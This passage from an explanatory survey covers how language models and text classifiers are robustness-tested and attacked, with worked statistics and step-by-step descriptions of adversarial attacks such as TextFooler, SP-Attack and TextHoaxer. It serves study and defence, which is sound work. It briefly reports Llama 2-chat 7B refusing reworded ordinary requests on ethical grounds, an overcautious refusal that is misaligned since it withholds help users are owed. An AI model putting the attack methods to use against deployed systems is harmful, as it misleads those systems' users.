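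None of the 18 verdicts on the valid counterparts of the same items changed. This fits the finding in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) that variation between runs matters most for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all for those near 0 or 1. Noise depends on the texts as well as the model, so the tester has to measure it on the texts in the test.

Unless testers also rerun the unedited prompt, they can easily mistake random variation in a model's answers for an effect of the edit. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compared reordering the options of multiple-choice questions with asking the same questions again unchanged. Only one model in that comparison, GPT-6-Luna, changed its answers clearly more often after reordering than after repetition.

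To show that a model is especially sensitive to one kind of edit, a tester needs a different kind of edit as a second control. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9 percent of them. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1 percent of the answers, so the result is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. The two edits should also be about the same size, because paraphrases that replaced more tokens generally changed more answers in the same study.

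### Comparing the pairs

Suppose a tester applies one fixed typo to 200 reviews. The classifier gets 180 right before the change and 168 right after it.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 164 | 16 | 180 |
| Wrong before | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

Write N for the number of texts, B for the number right before the change, L for the right answers lost and G for those gained. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of code for checking chip designs, uses these counts to define three measures:

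accuracy change = (G − L)/N = (4 − 16)/200 = −6 percentage points

share of right answers lost = L/B = 16/180 = 8.9 percent

share of texts whose correctness changed = (L + G)/N = 20/200 = 10 percent

The attack success rate is the share of right answers that the typo turns wrong. Accuracy alone understates the typo's effect, because the four repaired answers cancel four of the new errors. If the typo had broken 16 answers and repaired 16, accuracy would have stayed at 90 percent while 32 answers changed. Similarly, when *perturber* swapped easily confused words such as "of" and "off" in science questions, accuracy hardly changed, even though about fifty of each model's answers were different.

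Could the loss of 12 right answers be chance? McNemar's test looks only at the 20 reviews whose correctness changed, since the other 180 reveal nothing about the direction of the effect. If the typo made no difference, each of the 20 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 16 or more tosses out of 20 landing on one chosen side is

(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 6,196 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.006,

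where the five numbers count the ways to get 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20. Doubling this, because the typo might have helped instead, gives p ≈ 0.012. The result would be fairly surprising if the typo had no effect.

Without pairing, the two runs would be treated as separate samples of 200 reviews. The standard test for two proportions would then give p ≈ 0.07 for the same difference, which many researchers would call not statistically significant. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which uses McNemar's test to compare two language models, explains that pairing controls for the difficulty of each item.

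An approximate version of the test computes (|L − G| − 1)²/(L + G), which here is 121/20 = 6.05 and gives p ≈ 0.014. The library *evalci* (2026) uses the exact version when fewer than 25 pairs disagree and the approximation otherwise. Neither version is much use when very few pairs disagree. If five reviews changed and all five became wrong, the exact p would be 2/2⁵ = 0.06, so at least six have to change before p can fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

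The test assumes that the pairs are independent. If a tester applies five different typos to each of 40 reviews, the 200 pairs are not independent, because the classifier may fail on all five versions of a difficult review. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) had this problem with five pairs of runs for each programming task, so it also reported how many tasks gained and how many lost.

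Random variation between runs affects the measures differently. When a tester repeats a run without changing the reviews, gains and losses should balance on average, which is the null hypothesis of McNemar's test. The attack success rate is inflated by this variation because it counts losses and ignores gains. If a second run of the unchanged reviews loses five right answers and gains five, the attack success rate of doing nothing is 5/180, or 2.8 percent, and the typo's 8.9 percent should appear next to that figure. Testers also shouldn't drop the 20 reviews that were wrong at first and then compare accuracies, because accuracy on the remaining 180 cannot rise above the 100 percent they started with.

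### The power of a single word

A fixed change can be as small as one word. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) noticed that many successful attacks on classifiers had replaced only one word, and that the same word often worked on many texts. For example, adding "online" to business news repeatedly made a classifier label it technology news. The researchers proposed two measures of this weakness.

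The first, κ (kappa), describes a word. Take all the texts that the classifier labels correctly, and put the word w in place of each word of a text in turn. If the label becomes wrong for at least one position, w can flip that text. Then

κ(w) = the share of correctly labeled texts that w can flip.

The second, ρ (rho), describes the classifier. It is the share of all pairs of a text and a word in which the word cannot flip the text at any position. The two are linked by

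ρ = 1 − the average of κ(w) over the vocabulary.

For example, a test might use three texts and a vocabulary of four words. If one word can flip one text, another can flip two, and the remaining two words can flip none, the values of κ are 1/3, 2/3, 0 and 0. Their average is 1/4, so ρ is 0.75. This matches a direct count, since 9 of the 12 text-word pairs are safe.

Xu and colleagues computed both measures exactly for a BERT classifier of film reviews, which took 115 hours on a graphics processor. In the vocabulary, 95 percent of the words could each flip at least 12.4 percent of the reviews, and ρ was 83.8 percent. For a classifier of news topics, the figures were 6.5 and 90.9 percent.

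These numbers do not measure adversarial examples, because κ does not account for meaning. It counts a flip even when "dreadful" replaces "wonderful" and the classifier correctly changes its answer. It also counts a flip if the new word changes the answer at any position in the review. The reviews averaged 32 words, and in a review of that length, a word that works at only one position would succeed one time in 32 if placed at random. A κ of 12.4 percent is therefore compatible with a success rate from 0.4 to 12.4 percent for a single random placement.

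SP-Attack, which Xu and colleagues built on κ, does take meaning into account. It estimates κ from the classifier's gradients and keeps the 50 words with the highest values. It tries each of these words at each position in a text, checks the candidates on the classifier, and chooses among the successful ones by fluency and similarity to the original. A 43-word news item has 2,150 candidates. Against BERT, SP-Attack's success rate was 82.7 percent on news and 93.5 percent on film reviews. TextFooler, which may change many words, reached 65.2 and 72.4 percent. Human annotators judged that 87 percent of SP-Attack's news examples and 93 percent of its review examples kept their original label, so some of the classifier's apparent errors were not errors.

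SP-Defense retrains the classifier on texts with one changed word, and it selects many of these texts with gradients. On average over four datasets, it raised BERT's ρ by 14.6 points and lowered SP-Attack's success rate by 30.4 points, with little loss of accuracy on clean text. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, ρ rose by an average of 13.9 points and the success rate fell by 21.2 points, but the attack succeeded as often as before on film reviews.

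Attacks can succeed often even when ρ is high. After SP-Defense, BERT's estimated ρ for film reviews was 99.8 percent on training texts and 83.1 percent on test texts, but SP-Attack still flipped 61.8 percent of the reviews. The vocabulary has about 30,000 words, so even a ρ of 99.8 percent leaves an average of 60 words that can flip each text, and an attacker needs only one that also keeps the meaning.

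A one-word limit restricts the size of the edit but not how the attacker chooses it. Putting "online" at the start of every text is zero-iteration if the tester decides to do so in advance. SP-Attack, however, is a white-box search because it uses gradients to pick the words and queries to pick the position. Xu and colleagues describe an insider who computes the most powerful words and leaks them to someone else, who could then insert one without exploratory queries. As with UAT, that edit would look fixed but come from a search. With punctuation, too, a tester can fix one mark beforehand or search for the most damaging one.

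### When repeated tries become a search

Suppose a fixed edit flips a text with probability 5 percent, and a tester has ten such edits that succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of them flips the text is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

One edit would cause about 9 errors on the 180 reviews that the classifier got right. An attacker who could use whichever edit worked on each review would cause about 72, but choosing that edit requires the model's answers. This would therefore be a label-only attack, like keeping the best of ten random typos. The tester can avoid relying on feedback by reporting each edit's result separately.

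Picking one edit for the whole test after seeing the results is a milder form of feedback, but it also inflates the measured success rate. If all ten edits have a true success rate of 5 percent, the most successful one will, by chance, cause an average of about 14 errors in 180 reviews, or nearly 8 percent. *Brittlebench* reports a measure of this type, the drop in accuracy under the most damaging edit in each group. This is a reasonable estimate of the worst case, but it overstates the drop to expect from an edit chosen beforehand.

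The same arithmetic applies to significance tests. If ten edits have no effect and the tester checks each at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 40 percent. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten edits the threshold becomes 0.005, so the typo's effect in the worked example (p ≈ 0.012) would no longer be significant.

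A tester can choose the most damaging edit using half of the texts, then measure its effect on the other half. This is no longer a zero-iteration test, but the second half gives an unbiased estimate of how well the edit works on new texts.

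## What fixed changes show about a model's sensitivity

Fixed changes are more useful for measurement than for attack. A tester can try the same edit on every model, repeat the test a year later and compare the results directly. An attacker who wants as many errors as possible has little reason to stop at one fixed change, since a search will find more.

### Why a fixed edit makes a good probe

The success rate of a search attack depends on the search as well as on the model. Zeng and colleagues ran attacks against the same BERT classifier, with success rates from 12 to 90 percent. If TextFooler's rate falls from 90 percent on one model to 60 percent on another, the second model may be more robust, or TextFooler's search may suit it less well. The search also produces different texts for each model, whereas a fixed edit tests both on the same texts. With a fixed edit and identical settings,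 a changed answer comes either from the edit or from random variation.

Fixed edits also require far fewer queries than a search-based attack. TextFooler averaged 130.5 queries per text, or about 130,000 for a test of 1,000 texts. Testing a fixed edit on 1,000 texts takes 2,000 queries, one for each original and one for each edited version, or 3,000 if the originals are run twice.

Ordinary users can also run into these failures by accident. Someone typing on a phone may write "wonderfil", but is unlikely to type by chance the exact text that a search took 130 queries to find. An edit can be informative even if it is of no use to an attacker. Lin and colleagues (2025) describe their method as a probe, not a practical attack, and found that a meaningless edit changed whether many models refused a request.

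The drawback is that a fixed edit says little about the worst case. Let T be the fixed edit and C(x) the set of all acceptable edits of a text x, including T(x). Then

share of texts that fail under T ≤ share of texts that fail under at least one edit in C(x).

The right-hand side is the worst-case failure rate, so the fixed edit gives only a lower bound on it. A failure is firm evidence of a weakness, while a pass is weak evidence of robustness. Suppose the film-review classifier survives one fixed typo on all 180 reviews that it originally got right. At 95 percent confidence, its true failure rate under that typo could still be as high as

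1 − 0.05^(1/180) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 percent, and the result puts no limit at all on its failure rate under other edits.

### What models withstand

*Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tests models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, edited in three ways. The first edit made four typos, one after another, in each of a chosen share of the words: a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion. The second shuffled all the letters of the chosen words. Both left words of one or two letters unchanged. The third added invisible Unicode characters after every visible one, leaving the visible text intact. The table shows the percentage of problems that four of the models solved.

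| Model | Original text | Typos in 30% of words | Typos in all words | 30% of words shuffled | All words shuffled | One invisible character each | Three invisible characters each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 69.0 | 11.9 | 87.5 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 48.2 | 1.1 | 71.6 | 40.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
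| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 79.8 | 35.8 | 10.0 | 1.1 |

DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 90 percent of the problems with the letters shuffled in every eligible word, which makes a text almost unreadable for people. In 2020, RoBERTa performed close to chance on a different task when Eger and Benz shuffled the letters in 80 percent of the words. Typos did much more damage than shuffling. Zhuo and colleagues point out that shuffling keeps all of a word's letters, whereas typos remove some. Four typos in one word is also far more than most people make. Any one of the four kinds of typo alone lowered accuracy by no more than 40 percent.

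The table doesn't reliably show which company's models are most robust, because the instructions before each problem were in Chinese for DeepSeek and Qwen and in English for Llama. Comparisons within the Qwen3 family avoid this difference. With typos in 30 percent of words, the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights kept 29 percent of its original accuracy, the 8-billion model kept 49 percent and the 32-billion model kept 65 percent.

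A model that fails on edited text may still be able to handle the edit when given instructions. Qwen3-30B solved 43.4 percent of problems when an invisible character followed each visible one. It solved 66.0 percent when instructed to remove the meaningless characters first, and 78.8 percent with a worked example. A fixed edit measures the model's default behavior, which is what matters to a user who does not know the text was altered.

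Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *E-Bench*, made milder edits to 805 requests of the kind people send to chatbots. GPT-4 helped them reword 600 as paraphrases, shorter versions or informal speech. Automatic tools added one typing error per ten words to the other 205, and the researchers checked all the results by hand. GPT-4 then judged whether each model's answers beat an older model's. GPT-4's own win rate fell by 2.4 points on the reworded requests and 5.3 on the mistyped ones, while Llama 2-chat 7B's fell by 10.6 and 13.8.

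Combining the edits did more harm than expected from these figures. On paraphrased requests, typing errors cut GPT-4's win rate from 94.3 to 58.0 percent. The same rate of errors lowered it by only about five points on requests in their original wording. The two groups contained different requests, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap.

*E-Bench* may not be a pure zero-iteration test. Two of its typing-error tools, TextBugger and PWWS, were originally attacks that use a model's feedback to search for damaging edits, and Zhang and colleagues don't state in the main text what guided the edits here. If a model did, the errors are probably more harmful than those users would make.

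### Formatting and the scoring problem

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, the best-known work on prompt formatting, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied details such as capital letters, spacing and the marks that separate a question from its answer. For each of 53 tasks, they estimated the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of 320 formats. The median gap was 17 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6 points for GPT-3.5, and the largest gaps were 88 and 56 points. These gaps are between extremes, so a format chosen beforehand will usually have a smaller effect. The two models' figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers scored LLaMA by ranking the probabilities of the possible answers and GPT-3.5 by matching its written answer.

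Some of the reported sensitivity also came from faulty scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 12 versions of the instructions for each of six benchmarks. Under the usual automatic scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on one set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The automatic scoring had often marked right answers wrong because they did not have the expected form. Before attributing an error to an edit, a tester has to rule out such scoring errors, for example by reading a sample of the changed answers.

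Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation, but their human ratings support a weaker claim. For each benchmark, annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 versions. On 73 percent of the questions, the 12 answers were all right or all wrong. On the other 27 percent, the wording changed whether the model answered correctly, and this share rose to 48 percent on the hardest science benchmark. These changes hardly affect average accuracy because gains and losses cancel out.

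In tests of four models, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that a single prompt template is rarely the best or the worst for every question. On average, 54 percent of the variation in results for individual examples came from the combination of a particular template with a particular example. Because a template that helps with one question may hurt with another, its average result is a poor guide to any one answer.

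### Whether newer models are less sensitive

*Brittlebench*, which has some of the most useful results on commercial models, applies the same edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Its typos target about half of the words. A language model checked 2,400 of the edits most likely to damage the meaning and found only five that did. The first row below gives percent accuracy on the original questions, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

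| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 74.0 | 81.5 | 43.5 |
| Typos | −4.3 | −9.3 | −7.5 | −9.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces | −6.5 | −4.5 | −1.5 | −9.4 |
| Spaces around punctuation | −0.2 | −3.7 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | −1.9 | −0.8 | −4.6 | −21.6 |
| Free paraphrase | +0.1 | −4.6 | −0.2 | +3.2 |

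Paraphrases barely affected Claude Opus 4.5, but typos and extra spaces still lowered its score by several points. GPT-5 lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points under ten quite different edits, including spaces around punctuation, which hardly affected Claude or Qwen. GPT-5 may really be sensitive to these edits, or the runs may have differed in some unnoticed way. It is impossible to tell which from only one run per condition.

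Sensitivity to paraphrasing and formatting has probably fallen in at least some leading models, but sensitivity to typos remains. GPT-5.4, which is newer than Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, still lost about nine points when Zhu and colleagues mistyped one word in ten. Letting a model reason in writing helps only a little. On the three most harmful word-level edits, it reduced Claude's average loss from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

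*Brittlebench* also estimates how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the edits. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its variance splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

Suppose a model answers four questions, each written in four versions. It gets two questions right in every version, one right in two versions, and one wrong in every version. That makes 10 right answers out of 16, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 ≈ 0.234. The model's results vary between versions on only one question. The variance for that question is 0.25, so the average over the four questions is 0.0625. The brittleness score is this average divided by the total variance, 0.0625/0.234, or about 27 percent.

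The commercial models scored above roughly 25 percent, and most of the open-weight models scored around half. These scores are upper bounds, because random variation between runs counts as sensitivity to the edit. They are also shares of the total, so a model that gets nearly every question right can have a high score even if few of its answers change.

The most harmful edit in the table differs by model: extra spaces for Claude, typos for GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, and quotation marks for Llama. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern with simple set-membership questions, such as whether "North" is among four compass directions. Many prompt templates worked perfectly on only one or two of the seven models, and in one class of natural-language prompts no template worked perfectly on all seven. The researchers had expected the models to fail on the same templates.

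How sensitive a model appears can depend on which edit the tester chooses. In *Brittlebench*, adding five spaces to each end of the prompt left Qwen3-8B's accuracy at 78.5 percent, while adding five quotation marks to each end lowered it to 62.0 percent.

### Unusual tokens

One explanation for this sensitivity is that the tokenizer may split a typo such as "wonderfil" into tokens that the model has rarely or never seen together in training. But a typo also changes the letters, so we can't tell from typos alone which change affected the model. A better test keeps the letters and changes only the tokens, for instance by feeding the model "wonder" and "ful" instead of the single token "wonderful".

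Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested models on 20 benchmarks with the text split into tokens in unusual ways. With random splits, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4 percent of its normal performance on average, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7 percent and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1 percent. With one token per character, the figures were 90.8, 79.4 and 62.0 percent. The stronger models kept most of their performance even though none of the models had been trained on such splits.

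Zhuo and colleagues found the same in larger models. Splitting the text into one token per character reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy on the school problems from 94.1 to 91.4 percent and Llama 3.1 70B's from 93.6 to 88.3 percent. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy fell from 58.9 to 24.0 percent. Breaking up every word lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy by less than 3 points, but typos in 30 percent of the words lowered it by 46. Unusual tokens alone cannot explain most of the loss from typos, though they may explain much more of it in weak models.

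Tokenization can still make inserted letters more harmful. In another experiment, the researchers inserted a visible "A" between the characters of each problem, and Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 3.2 percent. Inserting two As at each place did less damage. The researchers suspected that the tokenizer had merged the single As with neighboring letters, which would make the noise harder to separate from the text. When they forced one token per character, two As no longer did less damage than one.

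In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) looked for the effect inside OLMo-2-7B. They gave the model programming problems split into tokens in standard and alternative ways, and compared the vectors it computed for the last token. As training progressed, the differences shrank in every layer they examined except the final one, where they grew. The pattern for typos was similar. The final layer's output is a rescaled copy of the previous layer's, so the growth there may be partly due to scale. Ordinary training seems to make the model treat different splits of a word more alike, even though the training data contains only the standard split.

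The standard way of splitting text into tokens is not always the best, so changing it can improve a model's answers as well as worsen them. Llama-3.1-8B's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, the model's accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent.

### Contexts that training tied to other answers

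Another explanation is that the edit makes the prompt resemble a different kind of text. A language model first learns to continue documents the way its training documents continued. If careless spelling often came before careless answers in those documents, a typo could make a poor answer more likely even when the model has identified the word. The catalog in *perturber* gives similar rationales for some of its edits, such as rewriting a request in another person's voice, but does not present them as findings.

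The clearest evidence comes from models not trained as assistants. When Zheng and colleagues gave such models correctly spelled questions with one token per character, the answers contained words like "hoome" and "gauests". The models apparently treated the odd tokens as misspellings and continued in the same style. Models trained to follow instructions wrote normally. To find out why, the researchers retrained a small Llama model in several ways. The important factor was putting the instruction and the response in separate turns of a conversation, so that the response no longer has to continue the style of the prompt.

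Some tasks can still lead instruction-trained models to copy an edit from the prompt. In programming tests, *Brittlebench* split words in the prompt and found the same splits in the models' code, such as "numbe r" for "number". Such a program will not run, even if its logic is right.

An edit can also change the type of response. When rewording made Llama 2-chat 7B's answers worse in *E-Bench*, the most common reason was that the model called something in the request untrue, and the next was that it declined on ethical grounds. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its safety training was overcautious, or that the model had adapted too closely to the original prompts.

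Accuracy can't detect such changes when there is no single right answer. *PARSE* (Lacalamita, 2026) therefore measures how the distribution of answers shifts. The framework rewrites a prompt with typos, with grammatical features from a list of 189 found in varieties of English, or in another dialect, then compares each version with its original. Lacalamita applied it to film recommendations and to ratings of whether sharing certain information is appropriate, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-7B.

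Grammatical changes had minimal effects, but typos and dialect changed the results significantly. The film recommendations moved toward higher-rated, more generic titles, and the privacy ratings became more restrictive. Random misreading should scatter the answers, but they shifted in a consistent direction across three models, which suggests that the form of the prompt carried a signal. Training to match human preferences may strengthen such signals. Lacalamita cites a study in which this training widened the performance gap between varieties of English from about 1 percent to as much as 17.1 percent.

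A tester can separate misreading from a change of context by checking whether the model restates an edited question correctly. Zhuo and colleagues sorted Qwen3-30B's responses this way. With typos in 30 percent of the words, the model restated 67.3 percent of the problems correctly and solved 70 percent of those. It restated 30.1 percent with errors and solved only 4 percent of those. The model therefore visibly misread the problem in most of its failures.

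But the model also got 30 percent of the correctly restated problems wrong, compared with 6 percent of all problems in the original text. Either the typos had an effect beyond misreading, or the sorting missed some mistakes. The second is a serious possibility because the same model did the sorting.

### Comparing next-token probabilities

An edit can change a model's probabilities without changing its final answer. If a typo lowers the film-review classifier's probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.60, the answer is still "positive", but the natural logarithm of the probability falls by 0.41. For a language model, the tester can compare the probability of the right next token before and after the edit. The test is still zero-iteration as long as nobody uses the probabilities to choose the edit.

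The probabilities of other tokens also help show how an edit affects the model. If the edit mainly makes the text hard to read, probability should spread over many wrong answers. If it suggests a different context, probability should move toward a recognizable type of answer, such as misspelled words or refusals. This distinction is imperfect because a model can also misread one word as another specific word.

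Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, connect these probabilities to the model's internal vectors. Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors that some layer computes for the original and edited prompts, p₀ and p₁ the probabilities of the right next token, and g the gradient of log p with respect to h at the original prompt. If the vectors are close enough for the gradient to be a good guide, then

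|log p₁ − log p₀| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖, approximately.

The edit can change the probability a lot only if it moves the vector far or the output is very sensitive to that movement. With a gradient of length 0.02 and a distance of 30, the bound on the change is 0.6, so the probability could fall from 0.90 to 0.49.

Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to 4 billion weights. On Qwen1.5-4B, typos moved the vectors most, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then paraphrases. *Brittlebench* likewise found typos more harmful than paraphrases on most models. But the distance a vector moves only limits how much the probability can change, and a large movement is harmless if its direction does not affect the answer.

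They also argue that the vectors for prompts with the same meaning get farther apart through a language model's layers, whereas those for pictures of the same kind get closer together in an image classifier. The evidence for this contrast is weak because they scaled the image vectors to equal length before measuring distances but did not scale the language models' vectors. The growing distances may therefore partly reflect longer vectors in later layers.

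In a further experiment, they forced the two vectors to be equal at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. This confirms that the effect passes through those vectors, but the result was almost guaranteed, because the later layers then receive the same vector for both prompts. The experiment does not explain why the edit changed the vector.

### Retraining on edited text

Retraining can test the two explanations more directly. A tester could train one copy of a model on correctly spelled text with random token splits and see whether it handles typos better than a copy trained with the usual splits. If it does, unfamiliar tokens were part of the problem. To test the effect of context, the tester could train a copy on edited and unedited prompts paired with equally good answers, so that the edit no longer predicts anything about the answer.

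Sadrieh trained models on several wordings of each instruction and examined the gradients from each wording. For 57 percent of the weights, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions, and averaging canceled about a fifth of the gradient's size. When training could change all the weights, two methods that resolve these conflicts before updating the weights nearly halved the variation in results for individual examples, with little loss of accuracy.

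Two less successful methods reward the model for giving similar outputs to different wordings or for computing similar internal vectors. In Sadrieh's tests, the gains from both did not carry over from the training data to the test data. Eger and Benz had seen a milder version of this with RoBERTa, which gained only half as much from training on other edits as from training on the tested one. A developer who retrains a model on one fixed edit therefore needs to test it on a different edit to find out whether it has become more robust in general.

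## Searching with queries to the model

An attacker who can query the target model can try many edits and use the model's output for each one to choose the next.

### How TextFooler chooses its edits

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the best-known score-based attack on text. TextFooler first ranks the words by their importance to the target model, which it measures by deleting each word in turn, querying the model with the shortened text and recording how far the probability of the right answer falls.

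Let F_y(x) be the probability that the model gives the right label y for the text x, and let x∖w be the text without the word w. If the label is still right after the deletion, the importance of w is

I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x∖w).

If the deletion changes the label to a wrong one, z, the formula adds the rise in the probability of z:

I(w) = [F_y(x) − F_y(x∖w)] + [F_z(x∖w) − F_z(x)].

The film-review classifier from the earlier examples labels "The plot is slow but the acting is truly wonderful" positive with probability 0.90. Suppose that deleting words has these effects:

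| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| acting | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| truly | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| plot | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| slow | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Deleting "wonderful" changes the label, so its score is 0.50 + 0.50. The score for "slow" is negative because the review sounds more favorable without the complaint.

TextFooler then drops very common words such as "the" and "is" from the ranking and starts with the most important remaining word. It looks up to 50 synonyms, discards those with a different part of speech, and uses a separate model to check that the changed text keeps nearly the same meaning. It tests only the synonyms that pass these checks on the target model. If any of them changes the label, TextFooler picks the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that most lowers the probability of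 the correct label and moves to the next word.

In the example, substituting "terrific" might lower the probability of "positive" to 0.61, and changing "acting" to "performance" might lower it to 0.54. If replacing "truly" with "really" then lowers it to 0.46, the classifier labels "The plot is slow but the performance is really terrific" as negative.

The word ranking accounts for much of the attack's success. When Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on BERT, the model's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 86.0 to 11.5 percent. When they changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3 percent. In a separate check, human judges gave reviews changed in an attack on another model the same label as the originals 92 percent of the time.

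TextFooler's search is greedy because it settles on one replacement before trying the next word. With ten synonyms for each of ten words, the review has 11¹⁰ versions, or about 26 billion, and TextFooler tries a few dozen of them. A text may therefore still have an adversarial version even if TextFooler fails to find one.

### How the number of queries grows

For the ten-word review, TextFooler needs 1 query for the original and 10 for the deletions. If it then tries ten synonyms for each of three words, that adds up to 30 more, for a total of 41. The total is lower if the meaning checks reject some synonyms or the label changes before the third word. In general, the number of queries is

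Q = 1 + n + k₁ + k₂ + … + kₘ,

where n is the number of words in the text, m is the number of words for which the attack tries synonyms, and each k is the number of synonyms it sends for one of those words. With the full 50 synonyms for three words, the ten-word review could take 161 queries. Removing the common words before the deletions would save five queries here, because "the" and "is" each appear twice and "but" appears once.

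Longer texts have more words to delete and usually need more replacements. These are the results of Jin and colleagues for BERT:

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Average queries | Queries per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 | 8.3 |
| News items | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 | 8.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 | 5.4 |
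| Long film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 5.3 |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 | 5.0 |

The number of queries rises roughly in proportion to the text's length. For a long film review, about 216 of the 1,134 queries are for the original and the versions with a word deleted, and the rest are for synonyms. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a model classify a real news article as fake, but much harder to make it classify a fake one as real, a difference that the average for the news articles doesn't show.

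An attacker can save queries by training a second model to predict which words matter. In *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks Using Target Information*, Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021) trained such a model on the target's answers to 5,000 texts. On one classifier of long film reviews, the attack then needed an average of 382.6 queries per text, down from 402.5 with a ranking learned without the target's answers. If each training text took one query, the attacker would have to attack about 250 reviews to save as many queries as the training used. On another classifier, the average rose slightly, from 440.2 to 444.4. Figures for queries per text can therefore understate how many queries an attack needs if they leave out those used for training.

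### When only the label comes back

TextFooler's method doesn't work if the target returns only a label. In the table of deletions, only deleting "wonderful" changes the label. The other four deletions leave it "positive", so the attacker can't tell that "acting" matters more than "plot".

Many label-only attacks solve this problem by working backward. They replace words with random synonyms until the label is wrong, and then make the text more like the original while keeping the label wrong. Suppose the classifier labels "The storyline is sluggish but the performance is genuinely marvelous" negative. The attacker can change "storyline" back to "plot" and keep the original word if the label is still negative. If changing "genuinely" back to "truly" makes the label positive again, the attacker undoes that change. Near the point where the label changes, the attacker can learn from the label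 alone which words can be restored.

Ye, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *TextHoaxer*, developed a more efficient way back. Their attack represents the changes as a matrix P with one row per word. Each row is the embedding of the substitute minus the embedding of the original word, so a row of zeros means that the word is unchanged. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. Add a small random matrix, giving V = P + βU, where U is random and β sets the size of the step.
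2. Turn V into a text. Starting with the largest row, replace each word with the synonym nearest to the point that its row indicates, and stop as soon as the target's label is wrong.
3. Use a separate model to compare this text and the current one with the original.
4. If the new text is more similar to the original, move P in the direction of U. If it is less similar, move P the opposite way.
5. Shrink the rows of P, so that some words return to their original form.

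The attack keeps the text most similar to the original that still gets a wrong label, and continues until it runs out of queries. Ye and colleagues call the attack gradient-based, but the gradient is an estimate of how the similarity score changes. The attack uses the target model only to check whether each text still gets a wrong label.

With 1,000 queries per text, TextHoaxer and the attacks compared with it all reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews to 1.0 percent. They had the same success rate because they started from the same random texts, and the drop came entirely from that start, before TextHoaxer made any improvement. The original TextFooler, which used the model's probabilities, had left accuracy at 11.5 percent. The attacks in the comparison are better judged by how close they got to the original text. TextHoaxer changed 11.9 percent of the words, compared with 14.5 percent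 for an older label-only attack and 16.3 percent for a version of TextFooler that used only labels.

Participants barely noticed the improvement when they ranked the results of six attacks by similarity to the original. The average ranks ranged only from 3.39 to 3.67, and TextHoaxer tied with the older label-only attack.

### A test on a commercial service

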